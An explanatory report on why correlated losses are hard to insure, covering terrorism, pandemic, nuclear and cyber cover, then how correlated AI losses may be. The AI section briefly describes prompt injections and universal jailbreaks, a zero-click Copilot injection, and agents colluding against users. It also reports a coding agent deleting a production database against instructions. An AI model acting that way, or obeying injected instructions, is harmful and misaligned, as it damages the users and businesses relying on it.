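# Why correlated losses are hard to insure, and what that means for governing AI through insurance

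## Why can insurers cover many separate losses but not one shared loss?

In an insurance contract, a policyholder pays a fixed sum, the premium, and the insurer promises to pay for certain losses. Insurers keep premiums low by pooling many policyholders' risks, which makes total losses predictable. Pooling depends on losses occurring separately, as house fires mostly do. Correlated losses tend to occur together because they share a cause, as when one storm damages houses along a whole coast. An insurer faces accumulation risk when one event could trigger claims on many of its policies at once.

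These ideas matter for AI because some researchers want insurers to help govern it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours a law requiring frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) to insure against catastrophic accidents, which would give insurers a reason to price and monitor the risk. A common objection is that one such accident could cause losses everywhere at once, and that correlated risks are uninsurable, meaning that private insurers will not cover them at a price buyers will pay, with limits high enough to matter. This objection is a rule of thumb, and how widely it applies depends on arithmetic that isn't specific to AI.

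### Pooling

An insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. In an average year, 100 policyholders claim and the insurer pays $100 million, or $10,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, meaning that one loss doesn't change the chance of another, the standard deviation of the yearly total (roughly, its typical distance from the average) is about $10 million, and claims exceed $126 million in only one year in 200. Each policyholder pays a modest premium to avoid a small chance of ruin, and the insurer can predict its own costs to within about 10%.

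Now let every pair of policies have a correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the two losses always come together. If each of n policies has variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation), the variance of the average loss per policy is

σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The formula above adds the variance of each of the n policies, σ², to the covariance of each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of policies, ρσ², and divides the sum by n². The 1/n part shrinks as the pool grows, which is the law of large numbers. The other part grows towards ρσ², and the insurer can't remove it by recruiting more customers.

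In the example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the total loss from $10 million to $100 million, as much as the expected loss. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to $315 million. If losses were independent, doubling the pool to 20,000 policies would cut the standard deviation per policy from $995 to $704. With a correlation of 0.01, doubling the pool cuts it only from about $10,000 to $9,975.

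Correlations this small are easy to miss. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, call them micro-correlations and show them in claims on the US federal flood insurance programme. The average correlation between two randomly chosen counties was 0.04, and for 91% of pairs the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the average correlation between the total claims of two groups of 100 counties was 0.23, and with groups of 500 it was 0.71. Likewise, if two insurers each held 10,000 of the policies in the example, and every pair of policies had a correlation of 0.01, their yearly totals would have a correlation of 0.99, so neither could usefully take over part of the other's risk.

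### The price of a bad year

In the extreme case, all 10,000 policyholders suffer their loss in the same year, once a century on average. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

To keep its promise it needs risk capital, money held beyond premiums to pay claims in a very bad year. Regulators set a minimum. The European Union's Solvency II rules, as Kousky (2018) notes, fix the yearly probability of insolvency at 0.5%, so an insurer must be able to survive all but the worst year in 200. Investors who put up this money want a return for exposing it to loss. Assume they want 8% a year more than the money earns in safe assets. If W is the total claims in the 1-in-200 year, and the premium income P also goes towards paying them, then

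P = expected loss + 0.08 × (W − P)

If the losses are independent, W is $126 million and the total premium P is $102 million, or 1.02 times the expected loss. If the loss is shared, W is $10 billion and P is $833 million, or 8.3 times the expected loss. Each policyholder would then pay about $83,000 a year instead of $10,200 for the same $1 million of cover against the same 1% chance of loss.

Nearly all of that is the cost of holding idle capital. For a shared loss with yearly probability p and a cost of capital c, each dollar of fully backed cover costs (p + c)/(1 + c). At c = 8%, this is never less than 7.4 cents, however unlikely the disaster. For a once-in-1,000-years event, it is 7.5 cents, or 75 times the expected loss.

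| How the losses relate | Standard deviation of yearly total | Total in the 1-in-200 year | Premium as a multiple of expected loss, capital at 8% a year | Same, if one year's premiums must fund the whole bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | $10 million | $126 million | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| ρ = 0.001 | $33 million | $185 million | 1.06 | 1.85 |
| ρ = 0.01 | $100 million | $358 million | 1.19 | 3.58 |
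| ρ = 0.1 | $315 million | $911 million | 1.60 | 9.1 |
| All together, once a century | $995 million | $10 billion | 8.3 | 100 |

The first four rows assume that the yearly total follows a bell curve. The last column follows the method of Kousky and Cooke, who also examine who would buy insurance at such prices. In their model, a homeowner faces a 1% chance of losing the house and values each extra dollar less as their wealth grows. If insurance is priced at 1.26 times the expected loss, it is worth buying for homeowners whose house makes up between 37.5% and 98.8% of their wealth. At 1.85 times the expected loss, that range narrows to between 75.5% and 98.2%, and at 3.58 times nobody buys.

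The conclusion that a correlation of 0.01 is enough to destroy a market depends heavily on the financing assumption. An insurer that can draw on outside investors' capital charges 1.19 times the expected loss at that correlation, and in a footnote to the first version of their paper, Kousky and Cooke accept that cheaper capital would lower the price. Weak correlation is therefore a minor problem for a well-financed insurer, but the common disaster raises the price to 8.3 times the expected loss, which is more than any homeowner in their model would pay.

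### Correlation, size and unknown odds

People who call a risk uninsurable often run together three difficulties that have different remedies.

A single correlation number is a poor description of how losses move together. A correlation (ρ) of 0.01 can come from mild yearly swings in the number of claims, or from an event that strikes every policyholder once in ten thousand years, with independent losses in all the other years. The standard deviation is about $100 million either way, but in the second case the insurer sees nothing unusual for generations and then owes $10 billion. This clustering of extremes is called tail dependence. It is measured as the probability that one loss exceeds a given percentile of its distribution when another loss has exceeded the same percentile of its own, as that percentile approaches 100. Two bell-curve losses have no tail dependence unless they are perfectly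 correlated, so models built on bell curves leave it out.

Severe disasters often cause large losses of several kinds at once. Floods and high winds can each occur alone, but a severe hurricane brings both. Kousky and Cooke found that large wind claims and large flood claims coincided in Florida between 2002 and 2006. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 also led to claims on cargo, floating casinos, health cover and life insurance, which earlier catastrophes had mostly not affected.

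Capital rules deal poorly with such events. A disaster expected once in ten thousand years lies beyond the 1-in-200 standard, so an insurer can sell cover against it without holding any capital for it. Kousky and Cooke point out that an insurer that manages its risk only up to a fixed percentile of losses has no reason to care how large the losses beyond it could be. Its customers have little reason to care either, because US state guarantee funds pay the claims of failed insurers.

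The size of losses is a separate problem from correlation, and a single policy can cause it. A loss distribution has a fat tail if, for large x, the probability of a loss greater than x is about kx^(−α), where k and α are positive constants. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely if α = 2, but only ten times less likely if α = 1. When α is 2 or below, the variance is infinite and past averages become a poor guide to future ones. When α is 1 or below, even the mean is infinite, and the average of the recorded losses tends to keep rising as the record grows. Kousky and Cooke found that US flood claims appeared to have infinite variance, and that combining counties in groups of 50 barely thinned the tail. For crop losses, groups of ten were enough to thin it. An insurer can protect itself with a policy limit, the most it will pay under a policy, but the policyholder or the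 victims then bear any loss above the limit.

Fat tails can also keep insurers from diversifying by sharing risks with each other. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden model this in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, assuming that an insurer's owners can lose no more than they have invested. When the tails are fat enough, an insurer can be worse off sharing a few risks than holding one, and sharing helps only when many insurers share many risks. No insurer gains by starting alone, so the market can fail even though the industry has enough capacity to spread the risk fully. A central body could help by coordinating the insurers.

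The remaining difficulty is not knowing the odds. Suppose the insurer in the example thinks the yearly chance of loss is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Its best estimate is still 1%, and the losses are still independent given the true figure. But any error in the estimate affects all 10,000 policies, so the standard deviation of the total loss rises from $10 million to about $51 million. Uncertainty about the odds therefore makes total losses more variable, much as correlation does. Insurers add a charge for this uncertainty, which *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) lists separately from the charge for ordinary fluctuation. More data can reduce the uncertainty if the risk stays stable long enough to be measured, but it can't remove the correlation between losses that have a common cause.

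### Berliner's criteria

The standard checklist for insurability is Berliner's nine criteria from 1982. The Geneva Association's *An Investigation into the Insurability of Pandemic Risk* (2020) sets them out in three groups.

- Actuarial: losses are random and independent, with probabilities the insurer can estimate; the largest possible loss from one event would not ruin it; the average loss per event is moderate; there are enough policyholders and losses to calculate from; and moral hazard and adverse selection are mild or manageable.
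- Market: the premium covers the insurer's costs, including capital, and buyers can afford it; the policy limit is high enough to make the policy worth having.
- Societal: the cover fits public policy and does not, for instance, encourage crime; and the law allows it.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Trout notes that it grows with the policy limit. Insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the policyholder, charging careless customers more and monitoring customers' behavior. Adverse selection arises when buyers know things about their own risk that the insurer does not, so the people most likely to claim are the most eager to buy.

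On a strict reading, a risk that fails any of the nine criteria is uninsurable. But the Geneva Association also quotes Berliner's remark that the limits of insurability "cannot be defined, but only analysed", and says that a risk is insurable whenever a buyer and an insurer agree on the cover and the price. These two positions are hard to reconcile. Insurers do cover hurricanes, which supports the looser one.

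### Why hurricane cover exists

Hurricane losses are not independent, but insurers can still cover them, largely by buying reinsurance, which is insurance that passes on part of their own risk. Suppose one reinsurer covers ten regions, each with an insurer like the one in the example and each facing its own $10 billion disaster once a century. If the disasters are independent of one another, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4%, just inside the 1-in-200 standard. The reinsurer can therefore back all ten insurers with a single $10 billion, and the premium falls from 8.3 times the expected loss to about 1.7. Pooling works across regions even though it fails among neighbours within one. It fails across regions too when a single cause, such as a pandemic, can hit them all at once.

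Insurers can also spread a shared loss over time by saving premiums in quiet years, although a disaster may arrive before the fund is large enough. Jaffee and Russell (1997), in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risks*, blame US insurers' reluctance to cover catastrophes mainly on the difficulty of holding so much cash in reserve. They write that accounting rules did not let insurers set up reserves for disasters that had not yet happened, the tax system gave them no incentive to save, and managers feared that a large pile of liquid assets would attract a takeover. Kousky and Cooke repeat an example of the tax problem in which an insurer collects $1,000 a year against a one-in-ten chance of a $10,000 loss. A 35% tax leaves it $650 from each quiet year. If the loss comes in year ten, the insurer has only $6,850 to cover it, though tax refunds for past years may make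 up some of the gap. A legislature could make some catastrophe cover cheaper by changing the tax and accounting rules for reserves, even if the hazard stayed the same.

Catastrophe bonds bring in investors from outside the industry. An insurer or reinsurer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds and puts the proceeds into low-risk securities. Investors receive the interest plus a share of the premiums, and they get their principal back when the bond matures unless a defined disaster, the trigger, has occurred. In that case the principal goes to pay claims. In 2007 the reinsurer Swiss Re arranged such a bond for British floods, with a trigger of flooding in at least four of fifty named places. The money is already available when disaster strikes, and no insurer has to keep it idle on its own balance sheet. But Kousky and Cooke are cautious about demand, because investors can lose everything,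 the models behind the prices are hard to follow, and the bonds are more closely tied to the rest of finance than their sellers had argued. One bond missed an interest payment when the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

Insurers can therefore cover hurricanes, but only within limits. *The market for catastrophe risk* reports that most insurers buy relatively little reinsurance against the very largest events, although in theory they need it most for those, and that its price is high relative to expected losses. The paper favours a restricted supply of capital as the explanation. US governments also cover some of the losses, through a federal programme for floods and state schemes for owners who cannot find a private policy. *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* uses the word "cataclysms" for losses that only the broad securities markets or the government can reinsure.

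### What "uninsurable" means

According to the Geneva Association, a risk can be uninsurable for buyers because nobody sells the policy, the policy covers too little, or some groups cannot afford it. An insurer can often replace one of these problems with another. In the shared-loss example, cutting the policy limit from $1 million to $100,000 reduces the insurer's claims in the bad year from $10 billion to $1 billion and each premium from about $83,000 to $8,300. The risk now looks insurable, but each policyholder bears nine-tenths of its own loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout et al., 2026), a report on insuring AI systems that act with little supervision, says that cover stays theoretical unless insurers can reliably profit from it at premiums customers are willing to pay.

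The result of that test can change while the hazard stays the same. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in California two years later, insurers revised their estimates, offered less cover and charged more for it. Their view of the odds had changed, and so had the amount of capital they were willing to put at risk. Whether a risk is uninsurable therefore depends on the price, the policy limit and the supply of capital at the time. Correlation makes a risk harder to insure because it worsens all three.

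## What happened when insurers faced terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents?

### Terrorism

Before 11 September 2001, commercial insurance policies in the United States normally provided "silent" coverage for terrorism, meaning that they neither named nor excluded the risk and insurers charged no premium for it. Trout finds it curious that American insurers had reacted little to earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then caused about $32.5 billion of insured losses, more than any previous event.

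Reinsurers bore about two-thirds of the insured losses from the September 11 attacks, according to the US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (Federal Insurance Office, 2026). *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks* recounts that they then sold less cover or sharply raised its price. Insurers began to add exclusions, clauses that remove a named kind of loss from a policy. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. As after Hurricane Andrew, insurers thought another disaster more likely and had less capital to put at risk.

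Congress feared that developers would be unable to borrow for buildings they could not insure. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 therefore created a government backstop, a state promise to pay losses above what private insurers will bear. Insurers must offer commercial customers terrorism cover on much the same terms as their other cover, though they can choose the price and customers can decline. In return, the Treasury shares the losses. With the figures for 2026, the scheme would work as follows:

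1. The Treasury Secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism and caused at least $5 million of losses.
2. The Treasury pays nothing unless certified attacks cost insurers more than $200 million in the calendar year. This is the trigger.
3. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance that the act covers.
4. The Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%.
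5. Once insured losses reach a cap of $100 billion in the year, neither the Treasury nor any insurer that has met its deductible owes more. Policyholders bear the rest.
6. The Treasury then recoups money through a surcharge on all commercial policies of the relevant kinds, including those of customers who bought no terrorism cover.

An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums and $700 million of terrorism losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The Treasury would pay the other $400 million.

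The amount the Treasury must recoup depends on a threshold, which is $58.7 billion for 2026 according to the Treasury's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025). If insurers' own payments fall short of the threshold or the total insured loss, whichever is smaller, the Treasury must collect 140% of the shortfall through a surcharge. Suppose an attack causes $40 billion in insured losses and the Treasury pays $15 billion of it. The surcharge must then raise $21 billion. If the insured losses are $100 billion and the Treasury pays half, the surcharge must raise only about $12 billion, though the Secretary may choose to recover more.

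Insured losses from September 11 were about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, almost exactly this threshold. If that attack were repeated, commercial policyholders would eventually repay nearly everything the Treasury had spent, plus 40%. For the industry as a whole, the scheme is therefore closer to a loan than a gift, unless an attack is considerably worse than September 11. The government can borrow after the disaster and collect over the following years, which solves insurers' problem of building up reserves beforehand.

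The Treasury has never certified an attack or paid a claim under the act. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025, excluding captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent companies). Congress meant the scheme to last three years while insurers built up their own data and capacity, but has extended it four times. In *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), the Congressional Research Service sees little apparent success in developing a longer-term private solution.

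The current act expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed a different bill with the same end date on 28 September (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Neither bill had become law by early December.

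### Who gains from the terrorism backstop

The US government charges insurers nothing in advance for reinsuring terrorism losses. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, wrote *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* when the scheme lapsed for 12 days in January 2015. It concluded that the scheme subsidised policyholders, many of them large businesses. Because the surcharge after an attack would fall on all commercial policyholders, the owner of a likely target pays less than the cost of the risk and has less reason to move to a safer area or spend more on security. Private reinsurers also lose business because they can't compete with free cover.

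Holtz-Eakin (2005), then the CBO's director, had made a similar argument to the Senate ten years earlier. But these are mostly arguments from incentives. The CBO found little evidence of how the scheme had changed what businesses did, and noted that firms find it hard to judge the benefits of precautions against terrorism.

Beider and Torregrosa (2020), in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, estimate that the scheme saves taxpayers money on average, because the surcharges would more than repay federal spending after all but an exceptionally large attack. It can still be called a subsidy, because low-risk policyholders support high-risk ones and taxpayers carry the risk of a catastrophe without being paid for it.

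By 2015 private insurers could probably have managed without much of this help. The CBO expected most of them to keep covering conventional attacks if the scheme ended, though with higher premiums and lower policy limits. For most insurers, the potential loss from an attack was between 8% and 12% of their capital, and they generally tried to keep it below 20%. Terrorism had been close to uninsurable in 2002 but was now largely insurable, at least for attacks with bombs and similar weapons.

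Ordinary commercial policies typically exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks. By some estimates, a nuclear attack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of losses. The act leaves the exclusions in place because it only requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover. The main exception is workers' compensation, which pays for injuries at work. State laws forbid insurers to exclude these attacks from it. Most businesses still have no other cover for such attacks after more than two decades of federal support.

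Britain had set up its own scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after the Irish Republican Army bombed the City of London the year before and reinsurers withdrew. Pool Re is a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) that reinsures its member insurers and is backed by a Treasury guarantee. Unlike the American scheme, it pays for the guarantee. The CBO reported in 2015 that the government's charge had risen from 10% to 50% of the premiums collected. Charging reduces the subsidy, but officials then have to decide what the guarantee is worth. Australia buys private reinsurance for part of its terrorism scheme, which gives some indication of what the market would charge.

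### Pandemics

Life insurers had planned for pandemics, and Trout finds that they came through COVID-19 fairly well. They had used records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra claims a pandemic might bring, and European capital rules required them to hold money to cover those claims. But insurers selling business-interruption cover, which replaces income a firm loses when it can't operate, took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and until courts ruled against them, many believed that their policies excluded pandemics.

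Preparation was only part of the difference. Suppose 0.5% of a life insurer's customers die in a normal year. If a pandemic raises deaths by a fifth, 0.6% die and claims also rise by a fifth, which is a serious loss but one the insurer can bear. But a lockdown can close most of the insured restaurants in a country in the same week. With better modelling, insurers would have anticipated that loss, but covering it would still have been expensive.

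The Geneva Association estimated that the world lost about $4.5 trillion of output in 2020, while insurers collected about $30 billion a year in business-interruption premiums. Insurers would need 150 years of those premiums to pay for that loss. The comparison overstates what they could have owed, because many firms had no business-interruption policy and no policy covers a country's whole output. But even a tenth of the loss would have used up 15 years of premiums.

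Insurers responded with clearer exclusions for infectious disease, and governments paid for much of the damage through wage support, grants and loans. Such rescues weaken the incentive to buy cover beforehand. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that governments can't credibly promise to withhold help after a major disaster, so they are implicit insurers even without a formal scheme. A formal scheme at least lets them charge for the risk.

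In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney proposed a Pandemic Risk Insurance Act modelled on the terrorism scheme. The Treasury would have paid 95% of insurers' losses above their deductibles, up to $750 billion a year. Insurers' trade associations replied that pandemics were uninsurable and asked the federal government to carry the whole risk, but Congress passed neither plan.

The terrorism model works poorly for pandemics. An attack damages one district, so businesses elsewhere can pay the surcharge afterwards, but a pandemic cuts off the income of most of the businesses that would have to pay it.

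### Nuclear accidents

Even before any nuclear accident, insurers were not offering affordable liability cover for reactors, and American utilities largely refused to build without it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, clarified who would be liable and added a government backstop. Insurers pooled their capacity in a joint body, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on this liability cover.

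On the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current figures, the act provides three layers of protection:

- American Nuclear Insurers covers each reactor site for up to $500 million.
- If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With some 95 reactors, this comes to roughly $15 billion.
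- Above that, the owners' liability ends, and Congress has undertaken to consider how to compensate the remaining victims.

Published figures for the second layer vary, mainly because some include a 5% surcharge, which brings the contribution to about $166 million per reactor, and others predate a 2023 inflation adjustment.

The first layer has been profitable, and insurers have gradually kept more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within their limit, and continued to sell cover. But private insurers still cover only a small part of the risk. Trout notes that, adjusted for inflation, the maximum cover is not substantially higher than in 1957.

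Insurers seem to have judged the risk of a serious nuclear accident well. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The US government's 1975 Rasmussen Report had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' figure was closer to the truth.

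There are two reasons to be careful with this result. A premium also includes the cost of capital and a charge for uncertainty, so part of the fifty-fold gap may reflect caution rather than better knowledge. And if the rate had stayed at one in 400, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a serious accident about every four years. No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island, so either the plants became much safer or the insurers' figure was too high for later decades.

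The insurers also tried to make premiums reflect safety. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and adds a surcharge where its engineers rate the risk as higher. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's assessments and with a mostly private safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body.

Utilities must belong to that institute to join their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of its two top executives. Owners have a direct reason to tolerate such policing, because under the second layer they would pay for one another's accidents. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting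 the same plants, so it is hard to separate the effect of insurance from that of government regulation.

The government priced federal indemnity, its promise to cover operators' liabilities, much more crudely. The fee was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed rate. Trout points out that an operator could lower the fee only by designing a less powerful plant, not by running one more carefully.

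### Cyberattacks and software failures

Cyber insurance is the strongest evidence that private insurers can cope with correlated losses. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused about $3 billion of insured losses. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Each event caused many losses at once, but neither led insurers to abandon the market or ask for a rescue.

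Trout infers that cyber insurers had priced such events fairly well. In 2017 their loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was only 32.4%, and premiums stayed stable for the next two years. Losses and prices jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to attackers exploiting the pandemic and the rush to remote work, but both have since returned to their earlier levels.

NotPetya is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the low loss ratio for cyber insurance leaves out much of the damage. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies, not cyber ones. The attack also revealed the same kind of silent coverage that had surprised insurers in 2001, and the property insurers could afford the losses.

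Cyber insurers have limited their losses through exclusions and separate, lower policy limits for catastrophic events, but they have not yet faced a very large loss. One 2023 estimate that Trout cites puts the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year cyber event in the US at $30 billion, ten times the cost of NotPetya. That is about two years of cyber premiums, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, puts at just over $14 billion a year. The think tank also describes persistent gaps in cover and volatile prices, and it calls for a separate federal reinsurance scheme for cyber risk. The market has absorbed moderate shared losses, which is more than the simple rule about correlated risk would predict, but a $30 billion loss would be much harder to absorb.

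### Does recognising a danger make it insurable?

Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price dangers competently once they have recognised them, even if the odds are uncertain, but fail badly with dangers they have not considered. Trout counts nuclear accidents, cyberattacks and pandemic deaths as successes, and September 11 and the side effects of lockdowns as failures. On this view, insurers should be able to price AI accidents, because they now know such accidents are possible. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has an interest in this optimistic conclusion, although the company did not fund the research.

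The lesson is partly right. Silent coverage caused most of insurers' losses in 2001, and insurers were surprised in 2020 by similar gaps between what they thought they had covered and what they had. But once insurers fully recognised the risk of terrorism after September 11, their first response was to exclude it. Many business-interruption insurers had also considered pandemics and believed they had excluded them, so their failure was partly in how they drafted their policies.

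The successes also depended on insurers taking on only a small part of the risk. Nuclear insurers cover $500 million of an accident that could cost many times more, and cyber insurers exclude or limit the worst scenarios. Their profits show that they can price the part they accept, but give little indication of whether anyone could price the rest. Once insurers had noticed a danger, they stopped covering it for free. They then either sold cover or excluded the danger, depending largely on how big the shared loss could be compared with the capital available to pay for it.

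## How correlated are AI losses, and what will insurers cover?

Most AI losses so far have had separate causes. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. Replit's coding agent, an AI system that plans and acts with little supervision, deleted a production database after being told to change nothing. Each error hurt one business, and insurers can pool such losses much as they pool losses from house fires.

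Insurers worry more about causes that many AI users share, such as a defect in a widely used model, an outage, an attack that works everywhere, a chain reaction among AI agents or a court ruling. None of these has yet caused a known large insured loss through AI. Two have precedents outside AI: software failures such as CrowdStrike's, and legal changes that helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

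### A defect in a shared model

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that many other firms build products on. In July 2026 Trout and colleagues reported that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, serve over 80% of deployments. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of the market for businesses' paid access to models over the internet, which would exclude firms that run open models on their own computers.

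How much this concentration matters depends on how many of a model's users a defect would harm. Suppose each of the three providers serves 27% of the customers of the insurer with 10,000 policies of $1 million each. If a defect at one provider causes a loss for one in 100 of that provider's users, the insurer receives 27 extra claims, costing $27 million, which it can easily absorb. If one in ten users suffers a loss, the extra claims cost $270 million, nearly three times what the insurer pays in an average year. If every user does, they cost $2.7 billion. A provider's market share limits how large the total loss can be, but nobody has measured how often a shared defect would lead to a claim.

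The clearest real example of a correlated AI failure is a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which made the model so agreeable that it reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. A bad update can reach all of a model's users at once, much faster than a bad habit would spread among a company's employees.

Trout and colleagues give two reasons why a defect might not spread so widely. Providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. But a backup helps only if someone notices the failure, and a faulty agent often keeps producing plausible but wrong answers instead of crashing.

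The backup may make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

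This is good evidence that buying from several providers diversifies risk less than it appears to. It is weaker evidence about insured losses, because the 60% applies only to questions that both models got wrong, and most wrong answers never lead to a claim. Models also differ in ways that matter to insurers. Trout and colleagues note that when researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability, the results varied widely, apparently because the developers had built different safeguards.

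### Outages and attacks

Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run. Cyber insurers have modelled cloud outages for years. Foundation model providers do not yet stay online as reliably as the cloud companies. But an outage is easier to contain than a hidden defect, because customers can see it and switch to a backup.

An attack that works on one copy of a model could work on many others because every copy has the same weaknesses. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards wherever the model is used. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read, and some injections can pass from one agent to the next. Researchers have shown that both attacks work, but neither has caused a major loss.

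*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) describes one near miss, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a prompt injection without the user clicking on anything. Another flaw affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customer data. Security researchers found most of the known flaws before attackers could exploit them at scale. Developers also rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives old flaws less time to harm users, although each rebuild can introduce new ones.

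AI can also cause correlated losses among companies that don't use it. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research organisation, list this among five sources of accumulation risk in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026). They expect AI to strengthen existing cyberattacks through better phishing and faster discovery of software flaws (Hinton, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, 2026).

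In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic restricted access at first so that defenders could fix their software. If criminals used a model like this, an insurer that has excluded AI from its liability policies could still face many claims under its cyber policies.

### Interacting agents

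AI agents from different companies increasingly deal with one another, and their interactions can go wrong even if each agent works as intended. Trout and colleagues distinguish agents that fail to coordinate, agents with conflicting goals, and agents that collude against their users or society. Any of these problems can escalate as agents react to one another, as trading algorithms have done in financial markets, causing sudden crashes.

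There is still little evidence on how correlated AI losses are. In one experiment, the same scam targeted two AI agents, and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, which left them overconfident about the security of the system they oversaw. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again.

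These episodes show that feedback between AI systems is possible, but insurers can't use them to estimate how often it would happen or what it would cost. Trout and colleagues doubt that more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time. Companies that build catastrophe models for insurers have only begun to classify them. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, for example, groups possible AI disasters into six families.

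### A change in the law

A single court ruling can make a common practice unlawful for thousands of companies at once. Insurers may then owe claims for conduct from years earlier, under policies whose premiums they set when the practice seemed safe and can't correct afterwards. Neither better engineering nor a different AI provider would prevent such a loss.

In Romanosky and Robinson's data, 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI (AI that creates text, images or other content) concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Most lawsuits were therefore about how companies build AI, whereas 599 of 713 publicly reported incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, which mostly come from how people use it. This suggests that a ruling on training data would cause large losses for a few developers, while a ruling on responsibility for an AI system's output could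 affect every business that uses one.

The largest known loss of this kind is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle copyright claims over pirated books. Its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

### Exclusions and limits

Since January 2026, American insurers have had the option of adding a standard AI exclusion to general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims for injury and damage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote the exclusion. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (libel, for example) caused by generative AI.

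Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley filed an exclusion for its specialty policies that rules out claims over a company's use and development of AI, its dealings with AI vendors, its staff training and its public statements about AI. If investors sued an executive for exaggerating what the company's AI could do, a policy with this exclusion would not pay.

State regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' applications to exclude AI losses by April 2026, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that more than 60 insurers applied during 2026. But approval allows insurers to exclude AI losses without requiring them to do so. The Insurance Services Office's forms appear in over 80% of American property and casualty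 policies, yet Romanosky and Robinson have no data on how many insurers have adopted its AI exclusions.

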